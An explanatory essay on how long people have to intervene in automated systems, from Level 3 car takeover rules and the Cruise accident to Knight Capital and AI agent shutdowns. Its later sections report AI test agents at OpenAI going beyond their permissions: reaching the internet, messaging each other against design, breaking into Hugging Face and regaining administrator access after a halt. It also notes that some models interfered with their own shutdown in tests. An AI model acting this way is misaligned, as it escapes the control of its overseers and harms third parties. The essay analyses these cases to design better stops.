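The first international rule of this kind, UN Regulation 157, covers automated lane keeping. The British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes this as one of the first commercially available systems to let drivers safely hand over control. The regulation took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations (2020) treaty record. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h. The version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h, but only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic (United Nations, *UN Regulation No. 157*, 2023). Above 60 km/h, the car must also be able to change lanes by itself to reach a safer place to stop.

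The regulation calls the takeover request a transition demand and the car's own stop a minimum risk manoeuvre. If the driver does nothing, events unfold like this:

| Time after the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a visual signal, adds a sound or vibration, and switches off any film or game on its own screens; it keeps driving |
| 4 s at the latest | Escalates the warning, which must now include vibration |
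| 10 s at the earliest | Begins its own stop and switches on the hazard lights |
| 13 s at the earliest, with some exceptions | Starts to change lanes, if that leads to a safer stopping place |
| About 19 s | Comes to rest, if it was travelling at 130 km/h and began braking at 10 s |

During its own stop, the car must aim to slow by no more than 4 metres per second every second, about half of what hard braking achieves. This gives the traffic behind more time to react. At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, the two stages come to:

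distance during the request = 36.1 × 10 ≈ 361 m

braking time = 36.1 ÷ 4 ≈ 9 s

braking distance = 36.1² ÷ (2 × 4) ≈ 163 m

The car therefore travels about 524 metres between making the request and stopping. For an event known in advance, such as reaching its motorway exit, the car must make the request early enough to stop before that point even if the driver never responds.

Ten seconds is more than three times the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds in the experiments that Zhang and colleagues pooled, but one driver who had no reason to hurry took 25.7 seconds.

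The regulation also requires the car to check in advance whether the driver could respond to a takeover request. The car must monitor at least two signs of availability, such as blinking and deliberate head movements. If it has not confirmed two of them within the last 30 seconds, it must warn the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must make a takeover request. It must also make a takeover request if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

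Suppose a driver falls asleep at 130 km/h and the car takes the full time each of these limits allows. It drives for 30 seconds before detecting this, 15 seconds with the warning on and 10 seconds with the request, then takes 9 seconds to stop. In those 64 seconds it travels more than 2 kilometres. The delay is acceptable at Level 3 because the system is still monitoring the road and has to avoid obstacles throughout. The Mountain View car allowed three and a half minutes, and nothing reliable was monitoring the road.

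### When there is no time to ask

The 10 seconds would be useless if the car needed a driver to avoid an obstacle 100 metres ahead. Regulation 157 therefore requires the car to be able to avoid a collision by stopping for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any speed at which it operates, whether or not it has issued a takeover request.

The regulation defines an emergency as a situation in which the car cannot avoid a collision by braking at less than 5 metres per second squared. The car must then act at once, using its full braking power if necessary, and may steer around the obstacle. It may cross a lane marking to do so only if its sensors show that this is at least as safe as braking and won't force another driver into braking they can't manage.

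The table shows what this means at 130 km/h when the lane ahead is completely blocked. The figures exclude the short delay in the brakes and apply to a road that allows braking at up to 8 metres per second squared.

| Distance at which the car detects the blockage | What the car can do |
|---|---|
| 524 m or more | Wait the full 10 seconds for the driver, then stop gently |
| 163 to 524 m | Stop gently, but only by starting to brake before the 10 seconds are over |
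| 130 to 163 m | Stop with firmer braking that does not yet count as an emergency |
| 81 to 130 m | Stop with emergency braking |
| Less than 81 m | Reduce the impact speed or steer around the blockage |

If the car detects the blockage at 300 metres, for example, it has to start braking after 3.8 seconds. Many drivers could take over by then, but nobody's safety depends on their doing so. The manufacturer has to set the system's maximum speed according to the range of its sensors, which is the same kind of limit that railways set in advance for trains.

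For a vehicle that cuts in, the regulation sets a formula. The car must avoid a collision if the time to collision, measured as the other vehicle enters its lane, is greater than:

speed difference ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The first term is the time margin a car needs to lose its extra speed while braking at 6 metres per second squared. The second allows about a third of a second before the car brakes fully. If a vehicle travelling 36 km/h (10 metres per second) slower cuts in, the formula gives 1.18 seconds, which is a gap of less than 12 metres. A driver with an average takeover time would hit the other vehicle before braking.

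The duty applies only if the other vehicle holds its speed and its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. The car must also avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view, but only at up to 60 km/h. Above that speed, it must "implement strategies to reduce the potential for a collision". In other situations, the regulation allows for crashes the car cannot avoid but forbids it to switch itself off. Autopilot, by contrast, often gave up control in the last second before impact.

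The regulation allows the car to override its driver, but only while a collision is imminent. The car may delay the driver's attempt to switch it off until the danger has passed, and it may weaken or ignore a steering movement that would itself cause a collision.

### The driver who responds too quickly

Regulation 157 gives more protection to a driver who does nothing than to one who reacts too soon. Once the car has requested a takeover, it can hand over control as soon as the driver holds the wheel and appears attentive. Drivers can appear attentive by looking mainly at the road ahead, which takes a second or two. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, people took 7 to 12 seconds to learn where the other cars were. A driver who grabs the wheel after 2 seconds gives up the remaining 8 of the 10 seconds for taking over and takes control of a car travelling at full speed.

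The regulation makes the handover slightly less abrupt. Afterward, the car is allowed to keep assisting with the steering and gradually reduce that help, and its ordinary emergency braking must stay on. But no rule requires the driver to use the full 10 seconds, and such a rule would be hard to write, since the driver may have seen something the car has not detected.

### A missed request in German and British law

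UN vehicle regulations bind manufacturers, so national law determines the legal consequences for a driver who misses a request to take over. Germany's Road Traffic Act lets drivers turn away from the road but requires them to stay alert enough to take over without delay, either on request or when it is obvious that the system can no longer drive properly. They legally remain the driver throughout, so missing a request can count as a breach of duty. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the "user-in-charge" is immune from prosecution for most driving offences while the car drives itself, but generally loses that immunity when the period allowed for taking over ends. An authorised car should also deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. Someone who has slept through the request can therefore become legally responsible for a car that is still steering itself to a stop, which is uncomfortably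 close to Elish's moral crumple zone. Both countries still need the fallback to stop the car, because the threat of liability doesn't.

### The global rules of June 2026

Regulation 157 covers one function on one type of road. On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted rules for automated driving generally, including cars without driver controls. A manufacturer must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a competent human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

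There are two texts because countries belong to two treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, as European countries do. Global Technical Regulation 26 comes under the other treaty, whose members include the United States. It is binding in a country only after that country writes it into its own law.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* projected that it would take effect in roughly a month, but the treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) is dated 30 July and gives countries six months to object. The regulation will fail if more than a fifth of the parties object. Otherwise it will take effect around the end of January 2027.

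The United States may take longer to adopt anything binding. Before the vote, NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the draft and how it might relate to future American rules. In July the agency began updating its voluntary guidance instead, and will accept comments on that for a year, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The new rules divide automated driving features into two types. One type may hand control to a "fallback user", who must be available to become the driver. The other has no fallback user, though people may be on board. The manufacturer's system has to assess whether the fallback user is available. During a handover, it also has to check that the user is suitably engaged, for instance that they are looking at the area relevant to driving. GlobalAutoRegs reports that, according to the drafters, relevant areas can include the mirrors, side windows, windscreen and instruments.

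The rules rely less on fixed tests than Regulation 157 does. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the World Forum in March that they depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented safety case and monitoring after sale than on pass/fail criteria. That suits a rule meant to cover both a motorway feature and a city taxi, which are unlikely to need the same number of seconds. But it leaves the manufacturer to justify how long its own users need. In April the European Commission proposed guidance that companies should test people besides their own engineers and explain how many they chose. A related proposal on testing the fallback dropped its references to user numbers and statistical methods. Since 20 trials provide little information about the slowest drivers, approval authorities will have to ask manufacturers for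 those numbers and methods.

### What if the fallback user stays silent?

A British paper of September 2026 lists a failed handover to the fallback user among the reasons for a car to stop itself, alongside collisions, faults and leaving the conditions the system was designed for. But some governments want the text to be clearer. Three months after the vote, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed amendments, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. The car would have to end the handover and stop itself if the time for a handover ran out and the user was not suitably engaged, or if there was too little time for a handover to begin with.

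The package also covers drivers who respond too quickly. The car would reduce its control gradually as the user took over, and could take control back if the user drove unsafely. The user would have to be able to reach the controls and have shown an appropriate response, which is a stricter test than a glance at the road. These are only proposals, and the working group's deadline for draft amendments is January 2029.

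China's new national standard requires a Level 3 system to carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre if the fallback user does not take over, and the system must be able to change lanes to do it. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the standard will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

The industry's usual term for the state the car must reach is "minimal risk condition", but the new UN rules use "mitigated risk condition". In May the drafters replaced a leftover "minimal risk manoeuvre" in an annex with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The newer term is more accurate, because a car that stops in a live motorway lane has reduced the risk of driving on with a broken sensor but has hardly made the risk minimal. Regulation 157 likewise requires the greatest reduction of risk "achievable under the given circumstances", which may mean stopping in the car's own lane.

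A softer word also makes it easier to call a bad stop a success, and the drafters have not settled what counts as a good one. The British paper lists open questions about how to define the condition, how to assess its risk and what the system must do afterwards. Canada wants the rules to require the car to choose a suitable stopping condition as well as try to reach one. An SAE proposal, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), says both types of feature must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules when they leave their intended conditions.

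In July the drafters also revised the guidance's example of a failure to reach a minimal risk condition. The example is now a car that doesn't reach a safe state in the way its manufacturer's safety case describes. They removed the provisions on the choice of stopping place and postponed the case in which a car stops as planned, but in a place that contributes to a collision before it moves again. The guidance is still a draft, which the World Forum may adopt in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

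### The car that stopped and then moved

An accident in San Francisco shows why the choice of stopping place matters. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

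The software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Moving out of traffic would have been sensible after a minor side impact. But with a person trapped beneath it, the car was already in the safest state available, and it left that state in an attempt to reach a safer one. Dekker and Woods warn of this kind of accident.

California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars later that month. Cruise recalled the software so that its cars would stay where they were after a similar collision.

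Regulation 157 does not cover driverless taxis, but it has two different rules on whether a stopped car may move again. When a car has stopped because nobody took over, the system must switch itself off, and the car must not move again "without manual input". The driver can reactivate the system only after restarting the engine. After an emergency manoeuvre, however, the system stays on and may drive off by itself. That makes sense if the car has just braked for a deer. If it has hit someone, what happens next depends on another clause, which requires the car to respond to any collision that a competent and careful driver could be expected to recognise. The Cruise car would have needed to recognise what kind of collision it had been in, and it did not.

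The rule should probably be that a car stays put after a collision unless it can establish that nobody is underneath or beside it. A car without the sensors to do this would have to wait for a person to look. A ban on all movement after a collision would have prevented the dragging, but it would also leave some cars on level crossings or in front of fire stations.

### Driverless cars that block the street

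A stopped car poses little danger to the people inside it, but it may hold up an ambulance on its way to someone else. In August 2023, a group of Cruise cars stopped in San Francisco's North Beach district and blocked traffic. The company said an overloaded mobile network had delayed contact between the cars and its remote staff. San Francisco's fire department complained repeatedly that year about driverless cars obstructing its crews.

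The same weakness appeared on a larger scale in December 2025, when a power cut turned off many of the city's traffic lights. Robotaxis run by Alphabet's Waymo stopped at junctions and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service. The company said its cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop and had crossed many such junctions that day. But the cars sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that the replies were late.

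A car that waits for a remote worker's approval has a person in the loop. Suppose each request takes 20 seconds to answer. A single request causes only a short delay, but if 100 cars send requests at once to ten workers, the last cars wait 200 seconds. Each stop may be reasonable for the car that makes it, but together the stops can close the road, which an assessment of one car at a time would miss.

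UN officials are now considering this dependence on people outside the car. In another paper, Britain distinguishes remote assistance, in which someone supplies information while the system keeps driving, from remote driving, in which a person takes over the driving. Remote termination, which disables the system until someone reverses the order, is a separate category. Britain suggests that later rules could set out what the car must do when expected remote support does not arrive.

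The new rules do prohibit automated cars from unreasonably disrupting the traffic around them, although under the draft guidance other drivers may still have to slow down for an automated car, as they do for any other. The system should also have a way to follow instructions from police officers and others who direct traffic, including an order to move out of the way. The manufacturer may provide this through remote intervention or by letting the officer drive the car. In a widespread power or network failure, remote intervention may not be available, and an officer can move only one car at a time.

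Regulation 157 leaves a similar problem on the motorway. The stopped car needs manual input before it moves again, which an unconscious driver cannot give, so it stays where it is until someone arrives. A driver approaching from behind at 130 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 136 metres to stop. On a straight road, drivers can usually see the car's flashing hazard lights from that far away, but they may not if the car is just beyond a bend. In that case, it is better for the car to take the extra seconds to reach the hard shoulder before stopping.

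### Planning for silence

Most of the provisions on AI describe what a person may or must do but don't specify what happens if that person does nothing. Regulation 157 treats inaction as an ordinary event and prescribes what the car must do. The driver can improve the outcome by taking over, but if the driver sleeps through every warning, the car still makes a controlled stop with its hazard lights on. Unlike the EU AI Act's stop clause, the regulation also sets conditions for restarting.

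This works because a car on a motorway has a state known in advance to be safer than continuing to drive blind, and because it can get there with its own sensors, brakes and steering. Either condition can fail. In a severe failure, such as a loss of power or a brake fault, the car may begin its stop immediately, and the regulation allows for the possibility that the system will no longer meet its requirements. The Cruise car could reach a safe state but couldn't detect that it was already in one. The cars stuck in the San Francisco power cut could stop without help, but some couldn't move out of the way until a person responded.

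## Whether trading systems and AI agents leave time to stop them

Automated systems can act fast and still leave people time to intervene. In August 2012, Knight Capital's trading software averaged almost 30,000 share trades every 20 seconds, which is about how long a Level 3 car can take to stop itself if its driver ignores every warning. But the software ran for about 45 minutes, and the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were active for days. People at Knight and at OpenAI got warnings before the worst of the harm and had the means to prevent it.

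### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight was an American broker that handled about 10% of trading in US listed shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, reconstructed Knight's failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

An automated router at Knight split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still held old code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg had once counted the shares traded so that it could stop when an order was complete, but Knight moved that function in 2005 and never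 retested Power Peg.

| Time on 1 August 2012 | What the system did | What staff saw and did |
|---|---|---|
| 8:01 a.m. | Began sending emails about an error, "Power Peg disabled" | A group of staff received 97 of these before the market opened, and nobody acted on them |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opened, and the eighth server sent orders without counting completed trades | Senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in one account |
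| Next 45 minutes | The server kept sending orders, and the other seven later began doing the same | Technicians searched for the cause and removed the new code from the seven correct servers, which made things worse |
| About 10:15 a.m. | The orders stopped | Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and $3.15 billion it had not meant to sell |

Staff had 89 minutes between the first email and the market's opening, plenty of time to find a faulty server. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

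After 9:30, staff noticed the problem quickly but could not understand it. The account collected positions from several sources, so staff could not easily tell where the new positions came from. Their monitoring screen gave no alarm, did not display the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and the SEC concluded that the firm's technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

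Without that guidance, they tried to repair the router while it was still trading. To do so they had to find the cause, but they could have disconnected it knowing only that something was badly wrong. They may have held back because disconnecting would also have interrupted genuine customers' orders. The failed repair shows that acting on a wrong diagnosis can do more harm than such an interruption.

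How much time they had depends on what they were trying to prevent. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account. On average, its unwanted positions grew by:

$6.65 billion ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million per second

At that rate, the account passed its limit in less than a second, too fast for a person to enforce it. But disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited Knight's unwanted positions to about $740 million. If the loss had shrunk in proportion, it would have been about $51 million instead of more than $460 million. The pace probably rose after the failed repair, so an early stop might have saved even more.

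Other investors would have benefited too. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10%. As a result, some investors got worse prices and others got better ones.

### Limits that apply before an order leaves

American law already required an automatic safeguard. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with its main requirements from July 2011. It sets no number of seconds. Instead, a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to block two kinds of order before they reach the market:

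- orders that would take a customer or the firm past a credit or capital threshold set in advance
- orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate others

This is a limit set in advance, like a speed limit on a railway. The broker must also review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

A limit that relied on people would have had to be far stricter. If Knight's staff needed five minutes to notice a fault, decide what to do and disconnect the router, keeping unwanted positions within $2 million would have meant trading no more than about $6,700 a second, roughly 1/370 of the rate the router reached. A router that handled around 1% of all trading in US listed shares could hardly have worked at that speed.

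Knight had not connected the account's limit to anything that could block an order. It also did not compare the orders leaving the router with those that had entered, even though the faulty code turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or nearly 19,000 per order. Knight capped the prices of some orders, but not of those it received before the market opened, which included all 212.

One of Knight's trading groups had an automatic stop that shut down certain strategies when they passed their profit-and-loss limits, so the firm's engineers knew how to build one. But when Knight assessed its compliance with the new rule, staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

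Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading. It fixed the system involved but did not check whether others could also send erroneous orders.

The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, its first enforcement action under the rule. The case supports automatic limits but also shows that a legal requirement can fail when a company certifies its own controls and nobody tests them against a realistic fault.

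### Twenty-three days from the first alert to the halt

The attack on Hugging Face left people much more time to stop it. The agents that carried it out came from OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI published a chronology of the attack in its August 2026 technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and some forbidden internet access |
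| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents probing the research network; on-call staff advise that OpenAI does not have to stop the test |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders discover that someone has gained administrator access to a shared software store; they take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet and start looking for test material on Hugging Face |
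| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | Another alert reaches OpenAI, with no apparent link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI halts the tests, connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the family of research models involved |

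OpenAI halted the tests 23 days after the June alert, 12 days after the agents reached the internet and a week after the intrusion ended, but only about a day after the alert of 19 July.

The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion acted slowly enough for people to intervene. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions over four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. Some may have come in quick bursts, and security staff would have had to distinguish the agents' actions from ordinary traffic. Still, the intrusion lasted about 140 times as long as Knight's 45 minutes.

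The conversations between agents were harder to follow. Perez cites an independent investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, which found that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Spread evenly over a week, that is about one every nine seconds. A person could not have read them all, but might only have needed to notice that agents OpenAI meant to keep apart were exchanging messages.

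Hugging Face could see the intrusion and stop it on its own systems, but it could not switch off the agents, which were running on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI had the power to do that but did not know about the damage. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected.

A stop on 27 June would have come two weeks before the break-in, but it might not have been enough. OpenAI interrupted the agents on 5 July, made repairs, and resumed testing two days later, before the managers responsible for the response understood that the agents were communicating or why that was important. The agents were on the internet the day after testing resumed, so the conditions for restarting mattered as much as the ability to stop.

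OpenAI also had an automatic review system that checks what agents do in its products, but it was not using the system in these tests. When OpenAI later ran the system on records from the incident, it flagged many of the dangerous actions. But that check was retrospective, and a fair trial would also count how often the system flags harmless work. Knight similarly had an automatic stop in one part of the company and none where the failure occurred.

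Most of the evidence on OpenAI's response comes from OpenAI, which accepts that it could have responded faster to some early signals. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked METR and Redwood to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis therefore does not independently check the decision of 27 June or the week after the break-in.

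### Less than five hours from order to shutdown

The US government got two Anthropic models withdrawn much faster in June. The withdrawal took longer than the widely reported 90 minutes that officials allowed.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon told officials on Thursday 11 June that it had found a way round the safeguards of Anthropic's new model. At least five other companies also contacted the government that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

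The models were still running when that deadline passed. Anthropic received the written order at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., roughly nine hours after the telephone call and less than five hours after the order. The 90-minute demand was still more specific than the AI Kill Switch Act, which sets no deadline for the stop itself.

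Officials and Anthropic spent most of that Friday disagreeing about whether to stop the models. Once Anthropic received a binding order, it could comply the same evening because it controlled access to both models. OpenAI had similar control over its test agents in July, but nobody had told OpenAI that the agents were attacking another company.

A quick stop can also be a mistake. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions a normal defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed out of proportion. Nobody has established whether the models would have caused harm if they had stayed online, or how soon, so the episode shows how fast a company can withdraw a model but not whether that was fast enough to prevent harm.

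Restoring access to Fable 5 took far longer than withdrawing it. Bove reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) that Anthropic had restored worldwide access by 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that the sudden loss of a model could disrupt its customers' work overnight. Smaller companies are more exposed because they are more likely to depend on one model. They can prepare by keeping an alternative ready, which also makes it easier for officials to order a stop.

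### Six places to halt an agent

Withdrawing a model doesn't necessarily stop an agent that uses it, because the agent's program runs separately. Something can continue after a halt at any of the six places that Perez lists.

| Where someone intervenes | Who usually controls it | What can continue or remain |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Other computers may carry out instructions the model has already issued |
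| Connections to tools and services | Organisation using the agent | The program may try again, switch to another tool or find another route |
| The server that runs the agent's program | Organisation using the agent, or a cloud company | The program can start again elsewhere, and the model still serves other users |
| The servers that run the model | Model provider | The program keeps running, with requests to other services already under way |
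| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Existing export controls cover who acquires chips, not what the chips do afterwards |
| The power supply | Electricity company or data centre | Effects on other computers remain, and the records needed to trace them may be lost |

Cutting the power at one site may not stop an AI model, because the same model may still be running at another. The Indian Express notes that AI systems run across many data centres, which have backup systems to save their work in an outage.

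Suppose an agent has scheduled 1,000 payments to leave a company's bank account that evening. At noon a manager discovers that the amounts are wrong and stops the agent. The bank will still make the payments, because it already has the instructions. The manager has until the evening to cancel them, but has to do it through the bank. Cutting the power to the agent's server first may destroy the list of payments to cancel.

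The channel through which agents communicate is a seventh place, as the July incident revealed and Perez also notes. On 20 July, OpenAI disabled 311 storage areas that its agents used to exchange messages. It also stopped the tests and cut the research systems' network connections. By 23 July it believed it had shut down every task involving that family of models, but it later found another version, which it shut down on 29 July.

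OpenAI owned or controlled nearly everything it had to stop, and still needed nine days to find it all. Several companies that each control one part of an agent would probably take longer. Stopping the agents also did not remove what they had produced. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found material stored by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access.

Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, so at least one effective stop has to be something the agent can't change. Few organisations seem to have tested such a stop. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, reported by ITPro, 79% lacked a tested way to shut down a running agent in real time. Surveys by software vendors aren't neutral, and an untested stop may still work. But Knight's technicians first tried their repair during the emergency,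 and it made the problem worse.

### Slow harms that are hard to see

Unfair hiring or benefits decisions can continue for months, which leaves people ample time to act once they know. The difficulty is that no single decision looks wrong. Suppose a recruitment program invites 40% of men and 30% of equally qualified women to interview. A standard formula estimates how many applicants of each sex an employer needs for an 80% chance of detecting the gap with an ordinary statistical test at the 5% level:

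*n* ≈ 7.84 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 353

An employer that receives ten applications from men and ten from women each week would need about 35 weeks to collect 700. An automatic alarm that uses the same test would take just as long, because it needs the same decisions. Testing the program on 700 old applications could reveal the gap before anyone used the program.

Stopping the program after eight months would protect later applicants but would not help the women it had already rejected. Each woman's time to act ended when the employer filled the job. Someone would have to reopen those decisions where possible, much as the manager had to cancel payments at the bank. A wrongly refused benefit is easier to correct because the agency can pay the arrears, although the family may have gone without food or missed rent in the meantime.

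The table applies the same comparison to hazards on timescales from milliseconds to months. The times are approximate. A person can stop a hazard only if they have noticed the problem and have a control that acts on it.

| Time budget | Hazard | Human stop | Automatic stop | Prior limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | A router sends one wrong order | No | Only a check before the order leaves | Caps on price and size |
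| Under 1 second | Unwanted trades pass $2 million at Knight's average rate | No | Yes, if the firm links its total position to the router | Capital threshold |
| 1 to 3 seconds | A vehicle cuts in front of a car | Sometimes, if the driver is already watching | Often, through emergency braking | Lower speed, longer gap |
| 10 seconds | A Level 3 car asks its driver to take over | Usually | Yes, the car stops itself | Permitted roads and speeds |
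| About 1 minute | A program is about to pay a fraudster | Yes, if a clerk is watching and can check the account | Yes, if software can recognise a suspicious account | Cap on payments |
| 45 minutes | Knight's unwanted trades accumulate | Yes, to reduce the loss, if staff know when to disconnect | Yes | Capital threshold |
| Hours | A halted agent has left payments scheduled at a bank | Yes, at the bank | Possibly, if the bank cancels them when the agent loses its access | Cap on scheduled payments |
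| Days | Test agents attack another company | Yes, if responders understand the alert | Yes, if a monitor outside the agents can end the test | Isolation and narrow permissions |
| Months | A program makes unfair hiring or benefits decisions | Yes for later applicants; people must reopen earlier decisions | Only after enough decisions to show a pattern | Testing on old cases, then a small trial |
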